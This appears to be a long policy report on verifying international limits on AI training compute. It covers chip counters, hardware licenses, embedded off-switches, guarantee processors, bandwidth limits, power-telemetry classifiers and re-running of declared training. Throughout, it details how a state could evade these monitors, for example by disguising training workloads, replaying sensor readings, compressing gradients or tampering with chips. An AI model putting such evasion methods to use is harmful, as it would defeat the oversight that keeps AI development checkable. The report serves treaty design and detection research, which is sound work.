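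Developers could avoid almost all traffic between sites by training the experts of a mixture-of-experts model separately and combining them at the end with a short round of fine-tuning. Ten experts trained with 9 × 10²³ FLOP each would produce a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, even though no single run exceeded 10²⁴. Seferis and Fist say this is the one case where their method would fail, and note that nobody has shown that separate training works at the frontier. A treaty could still forbid it by adding up the training compute of all the parts, but inspectors would have to examine the finished model, because the sites would have had no reason to communicate while the experts were training.

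Large training runs still need specialised chips from a handful of factories, and a register can follow those chips wherever they go. While that remains true, sceptics go too far when they conclude that compute limits cannot last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Mueller's argument that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so that governing it would require unrealistic control over all computing infrastructure. But if sites can work together undetected, a limit of 16 H100s per site protects nothing, because a state could have thousands of such sites. The capacity bound therefore holds only if all the unmonitored chips in the country together could not reach the ceiling. For runs of up to two years in 16-bit arithmetic, a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP leaves room for about 16,000 unmonitored H100s in the whole country, and a ceiling of 10²⁴ leaves room for 16.

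## Chip features that meter, cap or block computation

A verifier who works from chip-hours or power readings has to assume how efficiently the chips ran. The chips could instead report how many operations they performed. They could also stop working when they reach a limit, which would prevent some violations instead of only revealing them. Most of these checks would need only arithmetic once the hardware worked. But a state would have to trust readings from hardware that its rival owns and may have designed.

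### Counting operations on the chip

An operation counter records how many operations a chip has performed. The chip signs this total with its secret key, and the verifier adds up the totals from all the chips at a site. This is a Level 1 check, and it works for any obligation that limits the number of operations a site or country may perform.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the H100 already has counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses and data exchanged with other chips. But these counters were designed for debugging and are accessible through the firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip, so an owner who managed to change the firmware could probably change the readings too.

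Clock cycles are a cruder measure. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, prefers them because every AI chip can count them and most chips probably have several clocks, whose readings the firmware could compare to detect tampering. An H100 runs at about 1.8 billion cycles per second and performs at most about 550,000 16-bit operations per cycle, so a count of 10¹⁵ cycles means at most 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Like the capacity bound, this figure assumes full utilization, but it covers only the time the chip was running. A tamper-proof FLOP counter would record the actual operations, so the verifier would not have to guess the utilization.

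If the treaty limits each training run, the verifier still has to determine which operations belong to which run, although an exact total leaves less room for undeclared work.

### Licenses that run out

A chip can also stop when its count reaches a limit. In Petrie's design, a license is a small signed file that gives one particular chip an allowance of clock cycles. The chip uses it in four steps:

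1. At start-up, the chip checks the regulator's signature, compares the chip number in the license with its own, and confirms that it has not used this license before.
2. It permanently records the license as used and adds the allowance to its meter.
3. The meter counts down while the chip works.
4. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another license. Without one, it performs no further computation.

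The chip needs no internet connection, because its owner can request licenses by email and load them by hand. A treaty could use this mechanism to cap a country's total computation or to forbid any use of AI chips without approval. To check a cap, the verifier only has to add up the licenses it has issued. In Petrie's example, each license allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or about 6.4 days on an H100. A group of H100s that has received 1,800 of these licenses cannot have performed more than 10²⁴ 16-bit operations.

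Al Ramiah and colleagues, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe licensing as a pause button, because an international body could halt large training runs by refusing to renew licenses. How quickly this works depends on how much computation each license allows. Each license would have to last less than 28 hours to stop 10,000 H100s before they reach the MIRI draft's ceiling. Existing chips may not support licenses that short, because they would record each used license by burning a tiny fuse, and Petrie guesses that they have only tens or hundreds to spare. A chip with 100 spare fuses and a working life of five years would need licenses that last about 18 days, in which 10,000 H100s could perform 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number for each request and accept only a license that contains it. This needs no fuses but requires more frequent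 contact with the regulator.

Some designs slow the chip down instead of stopping it. In one from the American think tank RAND, chips without a valid license fall to 1% of their normal performance. That would be enough to enforce a high compute ceiling, but a low ceiling requires a complete stop, because 10,000 chips at 1% are as fast as 100 normal ones and would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 117 days. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) cites a commercial precedent for licensing, Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licenses to unlock certain chip functions, but describes research on licensing for AI as "nascent".

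Owners could also save up licenses to use after the regulator stops issuing new ones. Before each renewal, the regulator should therefore ask for a signed statement from the chip that it has used its earlier licenses.

### Off-switches throughout the chip

Firmware-based licensing can fail if an attacker defeats a single check. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of separate security blocks into each new chip. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as routing data, and disables it unless the block has recently received a valid license. An attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. One block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use only 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers 40,000 transistors a tight budget once designers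 add protection against attackers who measure a block's power use or disturb its voltage.

The blocks switch off by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in a shielded room. A smuggled chip would therefore stop working once its allowance ran out, wherever it was.

Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. If an attacker had to alter 5,000 blocks on each chip, that would take 50 million delicate edits. But violating the MIRI draft's ceiling takes only about 32 H100s, or 160,000 edits. That is still a lot of laboratory work, but a state could attempt it much more easily than 50 million edits. Off-switches, like chip registers and satellite searches, therefore give less protection when the ceiling is low.

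Any licensing scheme also gives power to whoever signs the licenses. If every license needed both an American and a Chinese signature, either government could shut down the other's data centers by refusing to sign. If one signature were enough, each government could license itself. Petrie's earlier report suggests requiring signatures from a share of the approved regulators, such as two thirds. If enough of those regulators came from neutral states, neither rival alone could license itself or block the other. An attacker could also permanently disable the chips by destroying every copy of the signing keys. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification mechanisms that also serve as enforcement tools. Counters without licenses avoid these dangers, so they would be a better starting point for two states that distrust each other.

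### Slow links between groups of chips

A treaty could allow a group of chips to serve models but not to join a larger training run. A limit on data exchange can separate these uses because chips that train together normally exchange far more data than chips that serve models. Under a "fixed set" rule, chips exchange data at full speed within an approved group, called a pod, but only slowly with chips outside it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, has an appendix on hardware for such rules. Koopmanschap and Barten find limits on bandwidth or delay in five of the eight proposals they compare. One proposed limit, 1 gigabyte (GB) per second, comes from a BIS request for comment.

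Suppose two pods of 256 H100s train a model with 70 billion parameters. Each pod processes different text and calculates gradients, the numbers that show how to adjust each parameter. The pods then have to combine their gradients. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, each pod sends

70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB

If each pod processes 2 million tokens between exchanges, the computation takes about 8 seconds at 40% utilization. Sending 140 GB at 1 GB per second takes 140 seconds, so the pods would spend about 94% of their time waiting. Together they would be much slower than a single pod, which could process the same 4 million tokens in 17 seconds.

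Serving text needs far less bandwidth. At peak speed, one pod could generate at most about 1.8 million tokens per second with this model, or about 7 megabytes (MB) per second at four bytes per token. Internet services also wrap each token in formatting data, which *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) puts at about 200 bytes. This raises the total to about 370 MB per second, still well below the limit.

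The limit must apply to the pod as a whole. If each of the 256 chips may send 1 GB per second, they can each send a different part of the gradients and finish in about half a second, so the rule would hardly slow training.

Newer training methods undermine even a well-worded bandwidth limit. The 146-fold compression used for Covenant-72B, a model of about this size, would reduce 140 GB to slightly less than 1 GB, which takes about a second to send. Pods could also communicate less often, and if they exchanged uncompressed gradients every 38 minutes, the interval used for INTELLECT-1, they would spend about 6% of their time waiting. With both methods, average traffic would fall to about 0.4 MB per second. A busy text service produces more than that, so any bandwidth limit that blocked the training run would also block the service.

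Covenant-72B used almost half of 10²⁴ FLOP, so a bandwidth limit already does little to enforce a ceiling that low. It may still slow much larger runs, because nobody has shown that such heavy compression works at the frontier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that Al Ramiah and colleagues themselves doubt the long-term usefulness of a bandwidth limit. The review also found no analysis of which limit would stop frontier training but allow other legitimate work.

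Chips with a built-in limit of this kind do not exist yet, but inspectors can impose one from outside. A network port rated at 10 gigabits per second carries at most 1.25 GB per second. If inspectors seal all of a pod's other external ports, they can check the limit by looking at the cables and seals. This Level 1 check doesn't depend on the chips, though inspectors must also rule out hidden links.

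### A guarantee processor for each chip

The most ambitious proposal is a device called a flexHEG, which could report on the training of a particular model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a sealed enclosure that holds an AI chip and a second, general-purpose "guarantee processor". This processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, so it can examine all the data and instructions that enter or leave the chip. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its signing keys and can also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

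The guarantee processors in a data center would combine their records and sign a statement about the whole training run, for example that it used less than 10²⁴ FLOP. The verifier would not learn the exact total or see the model. The devices could also certify that no model above the ceiling had ever been trained on a given set of chips. Ordinary operation counters can't establish this at a site that does several kinds of work.

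Reading a signed "yes" or "no" takes no skill, but writing the program that decides which operations belong to the same model is Level 2 work for machine-learning engineers. They would do it in advance, and both states would have to check the program before relying on it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the latest AI systems could write such software and other AI systems could check it. The treaty would then depend on the kind of models it restrains, so human engineers would be safer, although slower.

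The device could only report computations, or it could block those that break agreed rules. States could require several governments to approve any change to these rules. The device could also block the chip unless its owner installed regular firmware updates, for example every three months. A state with its own factories could still leave the system by making chips without the device. Petrie and colleagues also admit that some important distinctions cannot be detected from inside a chip. For example, a program that searches for weaknesses in computer systems performs the same operations whether its user wants to repair or exploit them.

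### Switching the chips off

Verified power-off requires no new chip features. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the draft by Scher and colleagues requires states to switch off hardware when other methods cannot show that its use is lawful, and that the verifier then continuously confirms it stays off. Inspectors can disconnect and seal the power cables, install cameras, and read a meter. This is a Level 1 check that inspectors could begin now.

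It also makes small violations much easier to detect. Thirty-two H100s draw about 22 kW, which is obvious in a hall where only lights and cameras should be using power. In a 10 MW data center where the other chips are working, the same draw is only 0.2% of consumption and could easily go unnoticed. Inspectors would still need to count the chips regularly, because someone could remove a few and run them elsewhere.

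The drawback is cost, since switching off 10,000 H100s would idle about $300 million of hardware at 2025 prices. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat complete shutdown as a last resort. They value the other mechanisms because letting permitted work continue makes an agreement more attractive. Powering off part of a site could still be useful. A state could run the chips whose work it can account for and switch off the rest until the verifier has better tools.

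### Whether the hardware can be trusted

Counters, licenses and guarantee processors work only if the chip is genuine, its firmware does what its makers claim, tampering leaves evidence, and both states trust the design. The verifier worries that the chip will give false readings, while the prover worries that it contains a hidden means of spying or sabotage.

A manufacturer or supplier could alter a chip before anyone installs it. According to Cankaya and colleagues, a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues found that no single method of checking a chip's design and production gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. One possible attack changes the chemical impurities in a few transistors and leaves the visible wiring intact. No software update can repair such a chip. Petrie recommends taking apart and imaging a random sample of chips. If a factory altered every chip, examining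 one could reveal the change if the laboratory recognised it. If only 32 of 10,000 chips were altered, the laboratory would have to destroy about 900, worth about $28 million, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip.

Firmware is easier to inspect, but its integrity depends on the manufacturer. Chips such as the H100 accept only firmware with the manufacturer's signature, which stops the owner from loading an altered version. But a government could force a manufacturer in its own country to sign a version that miscounts. An owner can also keep using an old version with a known flaw unless the chip has permanently raised the minimum version it accepts. Petrie and colleagues propose making the guarantee processor's design fully open source. Engineers from both states could then examine the code, and each device could sign a statement of which version it was running.

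The owner also has unlimited time with the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a RAND finding that the H100's security features do not protect it against physical attack. It argues that the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is also the standard nuclear inspectors apply. That standard is reasonable if inspectors return often enough to find the evidence. A flexHEG would help them because a device that has erased its keys can no longer sign anything, so they would know which device to examine.

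The hardest premise to satisfy is that both states trust the chip's design. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20 chip, citing calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* quotes the company's reply to lawmakers' proposals to add tracking devices to AI hardware: "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products." China had reason for concern even without proof of a back door, because American officials openly wanted chips that could report to them. American inspectors will have the same difficulty with Chinese designs as China builds more of its own AI chips.

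States could leave the chips unchanged and add external devices that both sides have examined. Baker and colleagues propose sensors and network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, and note that states could add some versions to existing hardware. The strongest versions would still require redesigned equipment next to the chips.

Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway for the cables connecting a data center to the outside world. It calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all data that enters or leaves. The verifier keeps the hashes, and the prover keeps the data. Later, the verifier selects random hashes, and the prover must produce the matching data in a secure facility, where checks can show whether it came from declared work. If the prover has misreported 0.1% of the records, a sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one misreported record.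 The gateway also rewrites message headers and changes the timing of messages, because a prover could use either to send hidden information.

The gateway contains no processor that both sides have to trust. Passive optical splitters copy the light in the cables, so each side can check the other's components with its own equipment. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

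The gateway is meant to stop the results of a secret training run from leaving through the network, but it doesn't stop the run itself. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter and fits on a memory stick, so guards would have to search everyone who leaves. Inspectors would then rely on control of the building instead of trust in the chips, and they understand building control much better.

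### How close the mechanisms are to use

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are pessimistic, including that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. Their example combines special-purpose verification devices in data centers with a separate data center that both sides have checked and that can analyse confidential data.

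Baker and colleagues are also hopeful about the long term, because they found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified. But until research makes substantial progress, they expect a prover to be able to get around both on-chip features and external devices. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated 20 mechanisms in April 2026. The table shows its ratings for the mechanisms discussed here and whether it classes each as a core mechanism for verifying a treaty between many states.

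| Mechanism | Readiness | Core mechanism for a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Operation counters | needs research and development | yes |
| Licenses enforced by hardware | needs research and development | no |
| Off-switches inside the chip | needs research and development | yes |
| Data limits built into the chip | speculative | no |
| Data limits in external equipment | near-term | no |
| FlexHEG | needs research and development | yes |
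| On-site inspection | deployable now | yes |

At that time, nobody had manufactured the embedded off-switch or the flexHEG, or tested either against physical attacks. The review adopts an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Even if work had begun in April 2026, the mechanisms would not be widespread until between late 2031 and 2034. The review projects that the concentration of chip production that makes such features enforceable will weaken between about 2032 and 2036, which leaves little time for delay.

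Harack and colleagues' estimate of five years is slightly shorter, probably because states can install external devices without waiting for owners to replace their chips. Firmware-based licensing could be faster still. In 2024, Petrie estimated that it could reach existing chips within 12 months in the best case, if they already had the necessary security features. But the prover could attack those chips physically, so this faster option would be less secure.

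There has been little visible progress since April. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, says that chips could reliably report who is running what, where and how much, but only "given trusted hardware". It lists designing efficient mechanisms and integrating them into data centers as future work.

The closest thing to a large pilot is Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's chip-tracking software. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that AI cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its chips must use the software, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026). CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes the requirement as covering only some overseas providers. The software already covers more than 100,000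 chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI has counted. It confirms which chips a provider has and where they are, so that the US Commerce Department can audit them. The announced requirement includes no limit on operations.

Fleet Intelligence can show whether chip checks work reliably across many sites, but not whether rival countries would accept them, because an American company runs it for American auditors. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programs in which independent experts try to defeat the mechanisms. A more useful test for a treaty would be to install the same external device in one American and one Chinese data center and invite each country's engineers to try to defeat the device in their own country.

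## Telling training from other work by telemetry

An operation counter gives the same total whether a chip trained a model or answered customers' questions. At any site large enough to break a training limit, the verifier therefore has to find out which the chips were doing. Engineers could read the prover's code, but a state may refuse to show it, so researchers have tried to recognise training from telemetry, such as readings of power, temperature and memory use, which show how hard a chip works but not what data it handles.

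In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cited classifiers that identified training with 95% accuracy when operators cooperated. It found no systematic test against operators who disguise their work, and no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Four studies published between June and November 2026 supply some of the missing evidence.

### The trace that training leaves

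Training runs the same forward pass as inference, then adds a backward pass and a parameter update, so it uses about three times as much energy to process the same text. A verifier who sees only the total energy cannot tell the two apart, because inference on about three times as much text would use the same amount.

The pattern of power draw over time is more informative. In training, the forward and backward passes consist mostly of multiplications and draw a lot of power. The chip then updates the parameters by fetching them from memory, changing them slightly and writing them back. Its arithmetic units spend most of the update waiting for memory, so power draw drops briefly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this dip distinguishes training from inference more clearly than anything else.

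Training on a large cluster also produces a slower cycle in power draw. The chips compute for a while, then exchange gradients, and all of them draw less power during the exchange. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, put the length of this cycle at about one second and the drop in power at about 30%. The swing is large enough to worry grid operators.

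Some inference looks very similar to training. A language model first processes the user's prompt, many tokens at once, and then generates its answer one token at a time. Memory speed limits generation, but processing prompts keeps the arithmetic units about as busy as training does. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari examined 286 ways of running a model without training it. In 101 of them, the number of operations the chip performed per byte moved to or from memory fell within the range of training. Average load is therefore a poor guide, and a classifier has to look at how the readings change.

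### Readings from inside the chip

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent to and received from the rest of the computer. Their software took each reading once a second, which did not noticeably slow the chip. In an earlier study, a profiling tool that took more detailed measurements made programs run 13 to 54 times slower.

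The experimenters recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, from a laptop graphics card to Nvidia's B200. Of these, 867 were training runs and 352 were inference runs. The other 185 were mostly scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video processing and idle chips. In 421 of the training runs, the experimenters disguised the training as something else.

The classifier is a random forest of 400 decision trees that vote. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to numbers that summarise a short window of readings, for example testing whether power rises and falls at regular intervals. On runs not used to build it, the forest classified 98.2% of 30-second windows correctly over the whole corpus. It caught 98.9% of the windows from training workloads and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training.

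A verifier cannot collect examples on every type of chip a state might own, so Rahman and Tajdari also fitted the forest to eight types and tested it on the ninth. Accuracy on undisguised work stayed above 99%. Examples from a single type were much less useful, and forests fitted to one consumer card often scored below 50% on data-center chips.

In each of five rounds, the experimenters invented new ways to hide training and then gave the classifier examples of them. The classifier learned to recognise every disguise it had been shown, but a real violator would try to use a new one. Rahman and Tajdari therefore left out each of 20 families of disguise in turn. The classifier recognised an average of 95.2% of the unfamiliar disguises, or 92.2% if the average includes attacks by someone who had studied the classifier. (Gargiulo and Kulp give the average as 98.2%, but that is the accuracy over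 the whole corpus.) The detection rate was below 90% for five families and only 43% for the hardest.

Disguises that spread training over several chips did much worse, and the forest detected at least 99.6% of them. Chips that train together have to exchange data in a regular pattern, which gives the classifier more evidence. This is encouraging, because any run near a treaty ceiling needs many chips. But the largest machine in the experiment had eight chips, while Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384.

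### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single H200. The probe senses the cable's magnetic field, which their equipment recorded about ten million times a second. They collected 930 ordinary five-second traces: 510 of training, 170 of inference and 250 of other work. The AI traces came from 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters.

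The random forest first separates AI work from other work, then training from other AI work. It was right 97% of the time on models it had not seen, compared with 55% for always answering "training". Accuracy was still about 95% even when the sampling rate was cut to roughly 38,000 measurements a second, so a treaty could use a simpler recorder.

Gargiulo and Kulp then tested four disguises in another 680 traces. The forest caught three of them at least 99% of the time without having been trained on them, and the fourth between 48% and 88% of the time. Adding a rule that detects the brief dip during the update raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98%. But they designed the rule for that disguise, so this result is little evidence that it would work on others.

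Hiding the training also cut its speed by 28% to 69% on the four models with reported figures, so a run that would normally take 100 days would take between 139 and 326. If the same losses applied to larger runs, a violator who wanted to exceed the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP within a year would need about 45 to 104 H100s instead of 32. The larger cluster would be easier to find by other means.

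The disguises that worked best in both experiments involved fine-tuning that changes only a small share of a model's parameters. Developers don't build new models this way, so telemetry may be better for checking limits on pre-training than limits on post-training, which are already harder to check by adding up chip-hours.

All the inference in this experiment was prompt reading, with no text generation. That matters because a classifier may learn what one set of recordings looks like instead of what training looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, applied two published versions of the forest to his own recordings from an H200. The version that had learned from disguised training caught three hidden runs but also flagged every window of innocent prompt reading. The version that had learned only from ordinary work flagged 2.4% of the prompt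 reading but missed one hidden run completely. The original accuracy figures did not predict either failure. This was a severe test, because Kimpson used a much smaller model and different recording settings, but a verifier would face similar differences at every new site.

### Who controls the sensor

Built-in readings are easy to collect because the chips already produce them, but they reach the verifier through software that the prover controls. A state could record readings during permitted work and replay them while its chips trained a model. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their results hold only if secure hardware protects the readings, and no such hardware has yet withstood an attack by a state.

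An external probe avoids this problem because the verifier owns it. The prover can change the current only by changing what the chip does. But the verifier needs physical access to install the probe and make sure nobody moves it. In the cable experiments, one probe measured one chip, so a hall of 10,000 chips would need 10,000 probes unless one probe can cover several chips, which nobody has tested.

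A fast probe also collects more information than the verifier needs. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used physical signals to recover the structure and parameters of neural networks. As with the sealed power meter, a state is more likely to accept a probe that reports only its result, which here is whether it detected training.

The two kinds of sensor can also check each other. Rahman and Tajdari ran 49 workloads on a desktop computer plugged into a household smart plug that measures power. The plug's readings rose and fell with the chip's, so a false report would probably have stood out. Some disguises also made the rest of the computer draw 180 to 230 watts, compared with about 70 to 80 watts during ordinary work, and only the plug detected this increase.

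### One meter for a whole site

Kimpson and colleagues asked whether a single meter on a data center's power supply could detect the rhythm of a large training run. That rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so they used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that tracks a changing frequency. In five-minute windows, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter only needs to take two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

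Only one of eight ways of disguising training often worked, and its best version hid 73% of the telemetry windows. But a verifier can keep watching, and a test that combined all the windows caught 87% of these runs within a day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. In small experiments, training with this disguise also needed 93% more computation to reach the same result.

These figures come from simulated power readings, because the companies that have real ones do not publish them. The simulation of training rests on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the simulation of inference themselves and had no data to test it against. They also left out batteries that even out a site's power draw. An operator might install these to reduce strain on the grid, and the verifier would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips.

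The method also depends on the training run using a large share of the site's power. In the simulation, it worked when training used as little as a fifth of the power for AI work. In a hall of 10,000 H100s, a fifth would be 2,000 chips, which at peak speed could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days. A violator could reach the same total over a year with 32 chips, or 0.3% of the hall, a far smaller share than any in the simulation. One meter per site might help enforce a ceiling of 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP, but enforcing a ceiling of 10²⁴ requires sensors much closer to the chips.

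### Looking for anything undeclared

A classifier needs examples of training, and the verifier can never collect examples of every disguise. Kimpson tested an alternative in which the verifier records what the declared work looks like and flags everything else. He used 23.4 hours of electrical current recordings from one H200 running a model with 168 million parameters. The monitor learned only from idle time, prompt reading and text generation, yet it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows containing hidden training, under five kinds of disguise. Those disguises did not include the light fine-tuning that the other classifiers missed most often.

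The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only 28 minutes of that time, and the alarm came while it was idle. Seeing no false alarms in 28 active minutes is still statistically compatible with a true rate of about six per hour of activity.

The recordings of declared work are the weak point. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor sounded an alarm almost constantly while the chip was idle, so a verifier would notice that mistake. But if the operator trains a model while the verifier is recording, the monitor may later miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors therefore have to supervise the recording. They should spread it over several days, because a monitor using one day's recordings flagged 29% of the same work on other days. They also have to test the monitor regularly by running training themselves.

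A site with one customer and one model could declare its work this way. A cloud company with thousands of customers would have to record every type of job they run, and nobody has measured how that effort grows with scale.

The table compares the four studies.

| Study | Sensor | Largest system tested | Lowest detection of an unfamiliar disguise | What the verifier must protect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
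| Rahman and Tajdari | nine built-in readings | 8 chips | 43% | the readings, from false reports |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | current probe | 1 chip | 48–88% without the extra rule | the probe |
| Kimpson | current probe | 1 chip | 99.9% | the probe and the reference recordings |
| Kimpson and colleagues | one meter per site | simulated data center | 27% of five-minute windows, 87% of runs within a day | the meter and the wiring behind it |

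### What a flag is worth

At a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, a compliant chip would be flagged about 88 times a day, because each day contains 2,880 thirty-second windows. A compliant data center with 10,000 chips would produce about 880,000 false flags a day.

Suppose 100 windows of forbidden training are mixed in with the 100,000 innocent ones. The classifier would catch about 99 of them, but only about 3% of its flags would be correct. In Rahman and Tajdari's test, 97% of the flags were correct because more than half of the runs in their corpus were training. If most states comply with the treaty, forbidden training will be rare and nearly every flag will be false.

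The verifier can improve on this by ignoring isolated flags. A training run that matters to a treaty lasts for hours or months and occupies many chips, so it should trigger flags repeatedly. False alarms may also repeat, because they are unlikely to occur at random. If they did, ten in a row on the same chip would almost never happen. Windows from the same job resemble each other, so an unusual but innocent program could set off the alarm for hours on every chip that runs it. Kimpson and colleagues mention several innocent sources of a steady rhythm, including bulk document processing and a chip's own power controls. Once inspectors have traced such a program, they can add it to the classifier's examples, so false alarms at a site should become less frequent over time.

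Even with a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the daily test would produce about one false alarm a day across 1,000 honest sites.

A flag can therefore justify an inspection but cannot prove a breach. Kimpson compares a flag to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which inspectors must investigate but which often has an innocent explanation. His monitor also flagged a run that calculated parameter updates and then discarded them all, so a flag doesn't even prove that anyone trained a model. The treaty should state in advance how many flags, over what period, entitle the verifier to an inspection, so that neither side can dismiss its own flags as noise while treating the other's as violations.

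### Expertise without a frontier model

All four methods are small and conventional. A random forest of a few hundred trees runs on an ordinary computer, and engineers can check which readings led to a flag. But an inspector with a checklist could not operate the system, because someone has to choose the examples it learns from, notice when a classifier has learned the quirks of one laboratory, and decide whether an unusual job explains an alarm. Recognising training by telemetry is therefore a Level 2 check.

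A violator might use a frontier model to invent disguises faster than engineers can collect examples of them. The verifier might then also want a capable model, to help its engineers generate examples more quickly. The check itself would still consist of sensors and a small classifier, and nobody would have to judge what a model can do.

Secrecy is a more awkward problem. In the last round of Rahman and Tajdari's experiment, attackers who had studied the classifier evaded it up to 94% of the time, until the defenders retrained it on examples of those attacks. A verifier would like to keep its classifier secret for that reason, but the prover will want to examine any device in its data centers before trusting it not to spy. If the verifier runs the classifier in its own country, the raw readings have to leave the prover's country. If it runs the classifier in a sealed box on site, the prover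 has to accept a box whose contents it has not fully seen. States could let both sides examine the sensor and keep only the classifier's parameters secret, but the prover would then have to trust that the secret part reports only flags.

### Where training and inference overlap

Small training runs are the simplest case in which correctly detecting training does not establish a violation. The MIRI draft leaves runs below 10²² FLOP unregulated, so a cloud company could lawfully let hundreds of customers fine-tune models below that limit, and a classifier would flag them all. The verifier would then need to know the size of each run, and power readings are poor evidence of size. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that, in the worst case, a power reading alone cannot rule out more hidden work than the machine could do in its declared number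 format.

Reinforcement learning raises a different difficulty because it alternates between generating attempts at a task and training on the results. No experiment's listed workloads include reinforcement learning. The closest test is in Kimpson's recordings, where a chip switched between generating text and training in episodes lasting five seconds to four minutes. His monitor detected all 188 episodes he scored, typically within three seconds. If the same chips generate the attempts and then update the model, a monitor would probably detect the updates.

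Developers can also run the two phases on separate chips. The chips that update the parameters would look like they were training, but those that generate attempts would look like they were serving customers, because the computation is the same. In the earlier example of a 100-billion-parameter model, generation made up about 77% of the operations. A classifier that labelled every chip correctly would count only the remaining 6 × 10²² FLOP as training. That is within the MIRI draft's post-training limit, even though the whole process used 2.6 times the limit.

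The verifier needs to know whether the generated text goes to customers or back into training, which power and temperature readings can't show. Network traffic can help, because chips that generate attempts for training must receive new parameters whenever the model changes, while chips that serve customers can use the same parameters for weeks. But this traffic stays inside the site, so the verifier would need network taps in the building and engineers to interpret the recorded data.

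Drafters can avoid part of the problem. The treaty can forbid any change to a model's parameters at sites licensed only for inference. Telemetry suits this rule because every confirmed update is a breach, so nobody has to classify the generation. Where training is allowed up to a limit, the treaty could count all generation on chips connected to the training cluster toward that limit, unless the developer shows that it served customers. This would sometimes count harmless work against the limit, but it would put the burden of proof on the developer, who has the records.

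## Re-running declared work and proving which model ran

Power readings can show that a chip is training a model, but not which model or with what code. A developer could show inspectors a lawful training program and run a different one. The verifier can check for this by repeating part of the declared work and comparing the results. When a model is used to answer questions, the operator can also supply a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a given answer.

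### Repeating parts of a training run

The best-known protocol for re-running training comes from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022). It would let inspectors check rules on large training runs while keeping the developer's models and data confidential. The check has five steps:

1. While a chip works, its firmware occasionally takes a snapshot of the model parameters in its memory and records a fingerprint of them (a hash).
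2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run. It contains the code, the settings, the training data in the order the model saw them, and checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved along the way.
3. Inspectors collect fingerprints from randomly chosen chips. For each one, the developer must show which run it came from and produce the matching parameters.
4. Inspectors pick random segments of the transcript, repeat the training from one checkpoint to the next, and compare their result with the developer's.
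5. If the results agree, inspectors check whether the run in the transcript obeyed the treaty.

A fingerprint that no transcript explains is evidence of an undeclared run. Fingerprints also help with chips that generate text for reinforcement learning, where telemetry fails, because these chips' fingerprints change with every model update.

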